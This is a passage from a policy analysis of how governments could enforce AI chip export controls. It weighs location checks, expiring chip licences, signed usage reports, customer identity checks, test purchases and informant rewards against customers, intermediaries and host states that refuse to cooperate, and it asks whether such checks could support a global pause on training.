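The taxonomy estimates that a network of several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The original study, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, gives the same figure but adds that the method is much less precise than GPS. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China,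 but not always Johor from Singapore or two neighbouring warehouses from each other.

A smuggler can keep the chip off the internet. The authority then knows that the chip has stopped responding and, if it keeps a register, who bought it, but not where it is. Chips also stop responding for innocent reasons. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that signal delay reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests following up anomalies with video calls or visits. An owner who refuses a visit is in much the same position as a data centre that won't name its customers, and the seller can withhold the next shipment.

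Location checks also don't identify who is using a chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that developers can get around them by renting compute in another country. The Chinese company that rents 800 H100s in Norway would pass every check, because the chips are in Norway.

### Licences that expire

An expiring licence would let the authority act without visiting the data centre. The designs in the taxonomy work roughly like this:

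1. The designer builds a public key into the chip. Whoever holds the matching private key can issue licences, which the chip can check but not create.
2. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends this to the key holder with a request for a licence.
3. If the key holder approves, it signs the number together with an allowance, such as 30 days of use or a quantity of computing.
4. The chip checks the signature and counts the allowance down as it works. The random number stops the owner from using an old licence again.
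5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops.

The most detailed design, by a researcher named Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The research organisation RAND has described a milder version in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. Without licences, the start-up's 2,000 chips would do the work of 20. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, though few of those customers would have gained much by attacking the lock in a laboratory.

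If a licence lasts 90 days, someone who steals 2,000 chips on the first day could finish the start-up's whole training run before the chips stop working. But if it lasts one day, a two-day failure at the key holder's office would stop every licensed chip in the world, including those in legitimate data centres.

If the allowance were measured in operations, the key holder could count compute without relying on the provider. An H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second performs about 10²¹ in 30 days, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations would use up roughly 10,000 monthly allowances. In principle, this count could expose a developer who splits a run among four providers.

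But the chip can't detect who is renting it. The licence goes to the owner, so a data centre with valid licences could still rent to a forbidden customer. To prevent this, the key holder would have to issue licences for named customers, and someone would still have to do the KYC checks that those licences enforce.

### Signed reports of what a chip has run

Some chips already produce limited signed reports. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is software that a data centre installs on its servers. According to Nvidia, the software collects measurements of a chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip), and the chip signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on request.

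A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not which model a customer trained. The software also records readings that could help a provider classify the work.

Researchers have proposed having chips record evidence of how a model was trained. In a scheme by Shavit that the taxonomy describes, the chip's firmware saves a snapshot of the model from time to time during training. It computes a hash of each snapshot, a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot, and stores the hash or sends it to a server the inspectors trust. Later the developer gives the inspectors an account of the training. The inspectors repeat parts of the training on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match the hashes.

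The inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a developer hid a 2,000-chip training run in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 2% of the chips would hold records of it. An inspector who picked 150 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one with those records (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). This assumes that the owner can't hide chips from the inspector or erase their records.

Another proposal, FlexHEG, puts a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure. The processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer, count operations and sign the totals. It might also prove that the owner had not run something forbidden, because it would account for all of the chip's computing. If anyone opened the enclosure, the processor would wipe its keys or permanently disable the chip. According to the taxonomy, nobody has published an estimate of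 how much this would slow the chip.

The H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, and using them would be cheaper. But Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they are the weakest option in the taxonomy because software with firmware access can reach them.

If an owner blocks a signed report, the chip is unaffected, so the authority has to impose a consequence, such as refusing to renew a licence.

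The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware of this kind, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If they started now, it would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts' estimates for a system that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

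### What Nvidia has agreed to

Location checks have progressed faster than the other proposals. Nvidia told Wccftech in December 2025 that customers could choose whether to install its location software. The software uses signed data and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers to estimate which country a chip is in, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

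On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can show BIS where their chips are. It also said it would keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is at most a few per cent of the world's AI compute. The signed checks work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200, although Transformer reports that others have demonstrated the delay method on H100s.

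Voltgrid News found no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed what it will do to a neocloud that doesn't comply. Nvidia could withhold chips, but that decision would be as much commercial as technical.

Nvidia has opposed remote shut-off. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, says that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A licence that stops the chip would conflict with this position, but Fleet Intelligence fits it because its software only reads data and can't change a server's settings.

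### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. In early December it was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval negotiators needed had agreed to include it, but that Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

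The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would accept inspections or companies' own declarations as well as signals from the chip, so the tracking may not involve the chip at all. If the Commerce Department accepts declarations, an uncooperative data centre could give a false one, just as it could in a KYC check.

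The industry has given mixed accounts of the signal method. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia hasn't confirmed the conversation, but the association's claim is hard to defend for country-level checks on new chips, given Nvidia's November announcement.

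The Act covers tracking but not shut-off, although Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring them. A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, or another law could require it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose such a law next year, which would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connected.

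The same defence package contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against Chinese companies remotely using chips in overseas data centres, the rental problem that location checks can't solve. Nvidia says it supports a law authorising BIS's remote-access rules.

### The new intermediaries

A chip-based permit would rely less on the data centre, but it would rely more on four other parties.

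The chip's designer decides what the chip measures and which firmware counts as genuine. With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia also runs the service that decides whether a chip passes. Outsiders can't easily take over this job. Intel offers a way to check Nvidia chips locally, but according to its documentation, the checker still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. Nvidia, which profits from selling the chips, would therefore produce much of the evidence that its customers had moved them.

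Permits built into chips also depend on the factory, which makes the chip and may put the secret keys into it. An employee who copied the keys could let a computer in Johor answer checks meant for a chip in Shenzhen. Factories also have to know who their customers are. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. A chip designer that used front companies this way could order chips without any lock.

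A chip company, a government or an international body could hold the signing key, and whoever holds it decides which chips may run. Anyone who stole the key could license any number of smuggled chips.

Finally, someone has to inspect chips for tampering. A sealed enclosure that shows signs of a break-in helps only if an inspector sees it, and a data centre or its government can still refuse to let inspectors in.

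There are far fewer chip designers and advanced chip factories than data centres, so a banned customer has less chance of finding a careless one. But a leaked signing key or a flaw in Nvidia's firmware could affect every chip of a given model, while a mistake at a data centre affects only the chips there.

### Chips already in use

Nobody can add new hardware to the millions of AI chips already in use. Some of them are in China, and C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still arriving there.

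The low estimate is that 290,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If they were all H100s in one connected cluster, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. But they are scattered among many owners, which makes a single large run much harder.

Supporters can reply that old chips wear out and become a smaller share of the total as companies install faster ones. If the world's compute doubled every year, today's chips would make up a sixteenth of it after four years. This shrinking share helps a rule aimed at whoever has the most compute, but not one aimed at a fixed level of dangerous capability, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Software updates could add location checks to some old chips if their owners agree to install the updates.

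### Attacks by the owner

Remote checks usually protect a device from strangers, but here the person with a reason to defeat them owns the chip. The taxonomy covers three kinds of attacker. A company trying to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for software bugs, which careful design can reduce. A well-funded criminal group could measure the chip's power use to work out its secrets, or disturb the voltage as it checks a licence. A state could open chips and alter their circuits, or tamper with the design or production so that every chip has a hidden weakness.

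Petrie's small security blocks may be vulnerable to the middle group. The taxonomy argues that 40,000 transistors leave little room for the defences bank cards use against such attacks. It also quotes RAND's warning that the H100's existing protections don't defend the chip against physical attack.

The taxonomy argues that protection needn't be perfect, as long as an attack costs more than compliance and leaves traces that inspectors can find. Opening chips is slow, and a state that wanted 100,000 working chips would have to do this 100,000 times. This argument is reasonable for attacks on individual chips, but not for a software flaw, which an evader can discover once and use on every chip. Evaders could also afford a good deal of laboratory work, since the profit on one smuggled rack of B300s is about $2.2 million.

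### New security holes

Hoefer argues that any tracking system would become a target, and that honest companies would bear most of the cost. In August 2025 Nvidia said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to the Taipei Times (2025).

This is a better argument against remote shut-off than against location checks. Someone who broke into a location system would learn where chips are, which is sensitive information, but the chips would keep working. According to The Decoder, software experts told Reuters that chips can report their location without becoming less secure. Nvidia has published the code of its own reporting software so that customers can examine it.

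An attacker who took over a licensing system could stop the chips, or threaten to. Nvidia says its processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and banks. A rule could exempt chips outside large data centres, but hospitals and banks also rent computing power from large data centres. The trusted areas built into earlier processors have a poor security record. Researchers repeatedly broke Intel's SGX, for example. If someone breaks the cryptography built into a chip, the owner may have to replace the chip.

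*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that reliable location reports could reduce the burden on honest owners by letting them prove that their chips haven't moved. If BIS accepted that proof, it would help a data centre in Malaysia that now needs a licence because of its country's reputation.

### Buyers who choose another chip

Foreign buyers who dislike the lock can look for chips without one. China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and a compulsory American licence would give Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips. The taxonomy cites a model in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the development of a rival country's chip industry.

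A rule covering every American designer would at least prevent customers from switching between them. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a requirement at its factories could reach many designers at once. But it wouldn't reach chips made in China, and analysts disagree about how far behind those are. The taxonomy cites one assessment that China is generations behind in key equipment and another that its latest chips are approaching recent Western designs. If the second is right, many buyers may have an alternative by the time the lock becomes widespread in the 2030s.

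### Abuse by the key holder

A government that can refuse to renew licences could shut down another country's AI industry during a trade dispute, or cut off a company that had criticised it. The export order of June 2026 took effect as soon as Anthropic received it. A key holder in the United States might receive a similar order covering every chip in a foreign country, and the data centres there could do nothing about it.

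Petrie and colleagues propose sharing the decision among several governments. If nine governments all had to approve, any one of them could stop the chips by withholding its signature. If only five of the nine had to approve, no single government could stop the chips, but the other four would have to trust the majority. Nobody has built such a system, and the taxonomy rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative.

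A narrower permit would do less damage. The key holder could be limited to licensing very large clusters, required to issue licences for long periods, and made to publish its reasons for any refusal, though each of these limits also gives evaders more time or room. Location checks avoid most of the problem because they give the key holder information but no power to shut chips off. That is probably why Congress and Nvidia have both come to support them, while shut-off remains a proposal.

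## Which enforcement designs hold up when someone refuses?

Licences built into chips are years away, so governments still depend on customers, intermediaries and host states, any of which may refuse openly or only pretend to cooperate.

The table grades ten designs against each kind of refusal. "Holds" means the refuser gains little, and "fails" means the design gives almost no protection. Nobody has tried most of these designs on compute, so the grades are based largely on evidence from other fields.

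| Design | Customer refuses | Intermediary refuses | Host state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden customers | Fails: a new company has a new name | Fails: nobody compares the names | Partly: chip sellers elsewhere still use the list |
| List of approved customers | Holds: no approval, no access | Partly: works if suppliers confirm approvals | Partly: local firms get no new chips but keep old ones |
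| Liability for knowing violations | Fails against a good lie | Fails: it pays not to ask | Fails if the firm has nothing to lose abroad |
| Liability for failing to check | Partly: stops silence, not forgery | Partly: depends on audits | Fails: auditors can't get in |
| Silence as a warning sign | Partly: stops silence, not lies | Holds while it wants more chips | Holds while its firms want more chips |
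| Next chips depend on present checks | Partly: stops silence, not lies | Holds if the next order is big enough | Holds until another supplier appears |
| Test purchases | Partly: expose providers that accept refusers | Holds if a penalty follows | Fails without the state's consent |
| Rewards for informants | Partly: an insider may name the owner | Holds for firms that can pay a fine | Partly: people can report, but fines are hard to collect |
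| Register of refused customers | Partly: until the customer forms a new company | Fails: one absent provider leaves a gap | Fails: a whole country is missing |
| Making access less valuable | Holds for some uses | Partly: works for models better than for chips | Partly: works only for closed models |

### Forbidden lists and approved lists

A list of forbidden customers places little burden on honest companies, since most notice it only if their name resembles one on the list. But a forbidden customer can get around it by setting up a company that isn't listed. Until September 2025, for example, a legally distinct subsidiary of a company on the US Entity List was generally free to buy.

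BIS then issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. An exporter who didn't know who owned a customer had to find out or apply for a licence, according to Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025). That would have made new shell companies much less useful. But six weeks later BIS (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a notice extending the suspension. The separate controls on companies with a Chinese parent still apply.

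With a list of approved customers, applicants must show that they qualify, so a company that won't identify itself gets nothing. BIS has had such a list for data centres since October 2024 (BIS, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). The Diffusion Rule would have let approved operators build in many countries without further permission. In return, those with the widest approval would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). A large cloud company might meet that requirement, but a small foreign one could not.

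A licence requirement doesn't stop buyers with forged licences unless suppliers check that the licences are genuine. American buyers of dangerous radioactive material need a licence. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how investigators working for Congress set up shell companies, forged a licence and sent copies to two vendors. Both sold them material that could cause billions of dollars of damage if someone spread it with explosives. The investigators refused the shipments at delivery. By buying twice, they also showed that a criminal might accumulate a quantity large enough to require stricter checks.

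GAO urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make vendors confirm such licences with the authority that issued them. The commissioners announced in March 2024 that they couldn't agree on the rule, and they had taken no further action two years later. Compute providers could avoid this problem if the authority published its list or signed each approval electronically.

A provider that doesn't care about the rules can still rent to an unapproved customer. The authority can respond by removing that provider, or every provider in a state that won't cooperate, from the list of approved chip buyers, but this doesn't affect chips those providers already have.

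The main burden falls on honest customers, who all have to apply and wait. BIS also planned a list of approved chip designers, and in April 2026 it extended the application deadline by about eight months, to the end of the year (BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026)). The roughly 20 companies that got GPT-5.6 early were also a kind of approved list, and nobody outside it knew how to join.

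### Liability for knowing and for failing to check

If a provider breaks the law only when it knows who its customer is, it has a reason not to find out. Suppose a proper check costs $1,500 per applicant, and one applicant in 1,000 is a forbidden customer worth $5 million in profit. If the check catches half of the forbidden customers, the provider also loses an average of $2,500 in profit per applicant, so skipping the check leaves it $4,000 better off per applicant.

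Export law's broad definition of knowledge helps only when there are obvious signs, and a customer with a good cover story doesn't produce any.

A government can instead punish a provider for failing to check a customer, whether or not that customer turns out to be forbidden. If inspectors examine 5% of the provider's files, a fine of more than $80,000 for each missing check would make checking worthwhile. But the provider could spend $50 on a form that never catches anyone and still satisfy an inspector who only looks for a completed form.

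Banks already face this kind of liability, and the results are poor. Findley and colleagues quote FATF's David Lewis as saying of banks' preventive measures that "there's a 100% failure rate". They also compared financial-secrecy rules across jurisdictions with how company agents there answered their emails. Places with stricter rules on paper did better, but the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation. In the United States, which didn't regulate these agents, 274 of the 660 replies offered a company without asking for any identification. Rules on checking therefore seem to help, but much less than intended.

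This also harms lawful customers. AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) found that when the researchers' emails raised the risk of terrorism or mentioned the American tax authority, agents made fewer anonymous offers but also followed the identification rules less often. This suggests that many agents avoided the customer instead of checking more carefully, and that they would have avoided an honest company that looked risky too.

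Neither kind of liability has much effect on a foreign provider whose government won't help collect a fine or admit an auditor. BIS can still put such a provider on the Entity List, which cuts off its supplies without the host state's help. According to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025), BIS warned in 2025 that it could list foreign companies for training models that might support weapons or military intelligence in embargoed countries, even if the companies had broken no rule.

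### Silence, and the supply of chips

The November 2026 rule sets a presumption against data centres that don't answer. This is one of the few designs that can work against all three kinds of refusal, because it applies no matter who is responsible for the missing answer. A false but complete answer defeats it, and it also counts against honest data centres whose contracts forbid them to name their customers.

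A data centre that wants more chips has a reason to answer questions, because sellers can refuse to supply it if it stays silent. Sellers have told some cloud companies to drop every Chinese customer or get no chips, which shows that the threat works but also harms lawful customers. The threat only deters a data centre if losing chips would matter more to it than the money a forbidden customer offers. In the shell-company experiment, offering to pay a premium made agents less likely to follow the rules.

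A host state can protect its providers from this pressure if it finds them another supplier. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, argues that this happened after Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. The former congressman voted for the 1998 law and now opposes new chip controls.

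The column also reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Those chips went to buyers in China, so they don't show that a data centre in Malaysia or Norway could replace Nvidia today. Washington could also press host states directly. Besides import restrictions, it could use Entity List designations when countries tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA.

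### Unannounced test purchases

An inspector can pose as a customer to find out whether a provider checks who its customers are. The inspector sets up a company with a hidden owner, applies for chips, and records what the provider asks. The inspector can withdraw before paying, so a test need not cost much.

Shops that sell cigarettes and alcohol provide the best evidence that testing changes behaviour. *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers* examined a programme in which a municipality gave shops information, sent in young-looking buyers and told the shops how they had done. The share of attempted purchases that shops refused rose from 70.4% to 95.8%, compared with a rise from 80.0% to 85.2% in a comparison group. The tested shops therefore improved by about 20 percentage points more, although their lower starting rate left them more room to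 improve.

The Community Preventive Services Task Force's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption* reviewed eight studies of tougher alcohol enforcement and found that sales to young-looking test buyers fell by a median of 42%. The effect fades if inspectors stop coming. Police checks in American bars and restaurants cut the likelihood of an illegal sale by 17% at first, but by only about 8% after three months, and there was no lasting effect in shops.

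Tests with disguised applicants can expose careless providers, but they are a poor way to certify careful ones. A provider that accepts half of all disguised applicants has an 87.5% chance of failing at least one of three tests. If it accepts 5%, inspectors would need 45 tests to have a 90% chance of catching it at least once. Finding the worst providers is still very useful, because a forbidden customer needs only one careless provider.

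Compute providers may be harder to fool than shops. A sales team negotiating a multimillion-dollar order will want to meet the customer and see its bank references, so inspectors would need convincing front companies with some history. Honest customers would lose little, unless nervous providers began turning away every unfamiliar company.

A test also achieves nothing if nobody acts on the result, as happened with the forged radioactive-material licences. Inspectors working abroad would need the host state's permission. Singapore, for example, is prosecuting people for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use the servers, and a foreign inspector who told that lie could be committing the same offence.

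### Rewards for informants

Somebody has to know who a hidden owner is, such as an accountant, an engineer or a salesperson. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay these people to report export violations. According to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, an informant whose original information led to penalties of more than $1 million could receive 10% to 30% of the fine. Informants could report anonymously, foreigners would qualify, and BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). It then went to the House.

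The bill copies a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has received reports from over 130 countries and helped produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. Penalties alone don't show that fraud has fallen. IAPS cites research suggesting that the programme reduced false financial reporting and deterred insider trading, but describes the evidence as thin.

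Chip cases show that enforcers need tips but may not always have to pay for them. Huawei's purchases from TSMC through front companies came to light only because an outside firm, TechInsights, took apart a Huawei product. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US authorities, but by then TSMC had shipped millions of chips, according to Lawfare. A $1 billion fine on TSMC could have earned whoever discovered the violation up to $300 million under the bill. But in Singapore, without this programme, an anonymous tip led to three arrests over $390 million of servers.

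FinCEN already pays whistleblowers who report money laundering and sanctions violations, but only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a BIS fine alone doesn't count. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* also mentions a Justice Department pilot programme and lawsuits over unpaid customs duties.

Rewards for informants are weakest against small foreign resellers. Such a reseller may have no American assets and too little money to pay a large fine, in which case the informant gets nothing. The country where the reseller operates might even prosecute the informant for revealing business secrets. Rewards should work better against large server makers and cloud companies that do business in the United States.

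BIS also has more leads than it can follow. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that many companies in Southeast Asia besides Megaspeed have come under suspicion. IAPS answers that insiders would bring better leads, backed by documents, and that some of the money from fines could pay for investigators.

Honest companies and their customers would face some false accusations. To discourage these, the SEC makes informants swear that their information is true and bans those who file frivolous reports. In the 2021 financial year, three-quarters of the SEC's informants had first raised the problem inside the company, so rewards don't seem to stop people from doing that.

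### A shared register of refusals

If 30 providers each wrongly accept a forbidden customer 5% of the time, a customer who tries them all has a 79% chance of getting in. A shared register could reduce that to about 5%, because the first provider to refuse the customer would enter the name and the other 29 would see it. Anthropic traced some of the false accounts on its service with help from companies that had seen the same activity, so sharing information can expose a customer whom one firm would miss.

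The customer can get around the register by forming a new company before each application. Findley and colleagues note that a shell company takes hours or days to set up and costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Thirty companies at $2,000 each would cost $60,000, about 0.3% of the $17.5 million that 1,000 chips cost per year at $2 per chip-hour. The register therefore has to list real owners, which brings back the problem of finding them.

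*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a refused customer can also split its work. The customer can instead go to a provider that never consults the register, or to a country whose law keeps all its providers out of the register.

The register would do the most harm to honest customers refused by mistake. Suppose each provider wrongly refuses 2% of honest customers. Without a register, a customer refused by one provider can apply to a second, and if the two decide independently, only 0.04% of honest customers will be refused by both. If every provider obeys the register, the 2% refused by the first provider will be refused everywhere. An entry should therefore prompt a new check instead of an automatic refusal, and it should give a reason, expire and be open to appeal.

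### Making illicit access less valuable

A supplier can also make access less useful to the people it wants to keep out, as Anthropic did with its October 2026 defences against distillation. These defences still work when a reseller hides its customers or a host state protects them, and they seem to affect few honest users.

A compute provider could give unidentified customers only small groups of chips with slow connections between them. These customers could run trained models or do modest experiments, but would struggle to train a large model. An honest company with a big job would have to identify itself, which is less demanding than checking every customer.

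The limit on chips works only if the provider is willing to impose it, whereas a developer can protect its own model wherever the customer is. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken that limit. Neither approach helps when a single answer is dangerous or when the customer can download a good enough model.

### One hidden owner, three designs

Suppose a company registered in Ireland asks to rent 1,000 H100s from a small provider in Poland for a year. The company's papers show an Irish director and two holding companies, but a Chinese AI developer owns 60% of the company through those holding companies. The chips come to about 15.8 million TPP, so renting them to a company with a Chinese parent requires a US licence.

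If the rules use a forbidden list and punish only knowing violations, the provider searches the list for the company and its director, finds neither, and signs the contract. The company has its chips within days. Even if the Chinese developer is on the list, the provider hasn't connected it with the customer, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it had.

If a provider's future chip supply depends on the checks it does now, it has to ask who owns the company renting its chips. The company may refuse to answer. At a 20% profit margin, the provider makes $3.5 million a year from the rental. If it plans to buy another 2,000 chips and expects them to be equally profitable, keeping this customer would cost it $7 million a year in lost profit, so it turns the company away. If it plans to buy only 500, it would lose $1.75 million and might keep the customer. The threat of losing future chips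 is weakest against a provider that is hardly growing and depends on one big client. The company could also name a friend of the director as its owner and send a passport, which would give the provider an answer to pass on, and the next chips may ship.

With an approved list, the company has to convince a central authority, which can consult tax records, foreign registers and intelligence reports that no small provider could see. If the authority wrongly approves 5% of such applicants, the company has a 5% chance of approval, no matter how many providers it tries. But a wrong approval would give it access to all of them at once. An honest Irish start-up with a complicated ownership structure would face the same questions and the same wait. If Poland hadn't adopted the list, the provider could ignore it unless its chip seller insisted.

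A well-prepared lie could defeat all three designs, but an engineer at the provider might notice that the customer's staff work during business hours in China and write to colleagues in Beijing. If BIS took the year's rent as the value of the transaction, the maximum fine would be $35 million. A fine of that size could earn the engineer between $3.5 million and $10.5 million for reporting the case, but only if the provider were able to pay it.

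### Could customer checks support a pause on AI training?

Some researchers want know-your-customer (KYC) checks to help enforce an international halt to the largest training runs. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into chips, tracking of chips and their users, and controls on production and exports. KYC checks are part of the tracking. They argue that the system is liable to collapse if any of the three parts is missing.

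They mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible ceiling for one training run. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the company with 1,000 H100s would reach it in about 290 days. Providers would therefore have to stop some fairly small customers as well as very large ones.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts should lower the ceiling when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. If the ceiling were 10²⁴ operations, the same company would reach it in 29 days.

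A pause would also require providers to refuse some of their largest and most respectable customers, whereas ordinary checks require them to turn away only a few suspicious ones. A provider that secretly kept serving those large customers could charge a high price, because every honest competitor would have stopped.

Customer checks could start sooner than the rest of the plan. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as near-term, but finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips, are the least developed. It notes that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute. A pause that began soon would therefore depend on self-reporting, customer checks and export controls, with little independent evidence to back them up.

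States that stay outside the agreement are the biggest difficulty. Their companies might rent chips from providers in member states, and know-your-customer (KYC) checks could stop some of those rentals. But the checks have no effect on a government that trains a model in its own data centre, because that government would be checking itself.

Supporters of a pause hope to use the chip supply to influence those who do not join. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Belfield's proposal for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it followed that model closely, states would accept inspections in return for access to the technology. That exchange could persuade a country that has to import its chips, but would have much less influence on one that makes its own.

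China is the obvious example of a country that could refuse. If a Huawei accelerator does half as much useful work as an H100, 1% of the accelerators Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 could together perform 10²⁵ operations in about 100 days. Inspectors might detect an undeclared data centre from its heat in infrared images, but they would still need some way to make China stop.

A pause without China would work only if Chinese developers couldn't train strong models on the chips they have, or if they chose to stop too. Neither is safe to assume. The leading downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are on average only about three months behind the best closed ones, so a one-year pause that didn't bind Chinese developers could put them ahead.

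A treaty that took effect only once China had joined would avoid this. Each government could then use customer checks on its own companies, while foreign inspectors checked the governments.
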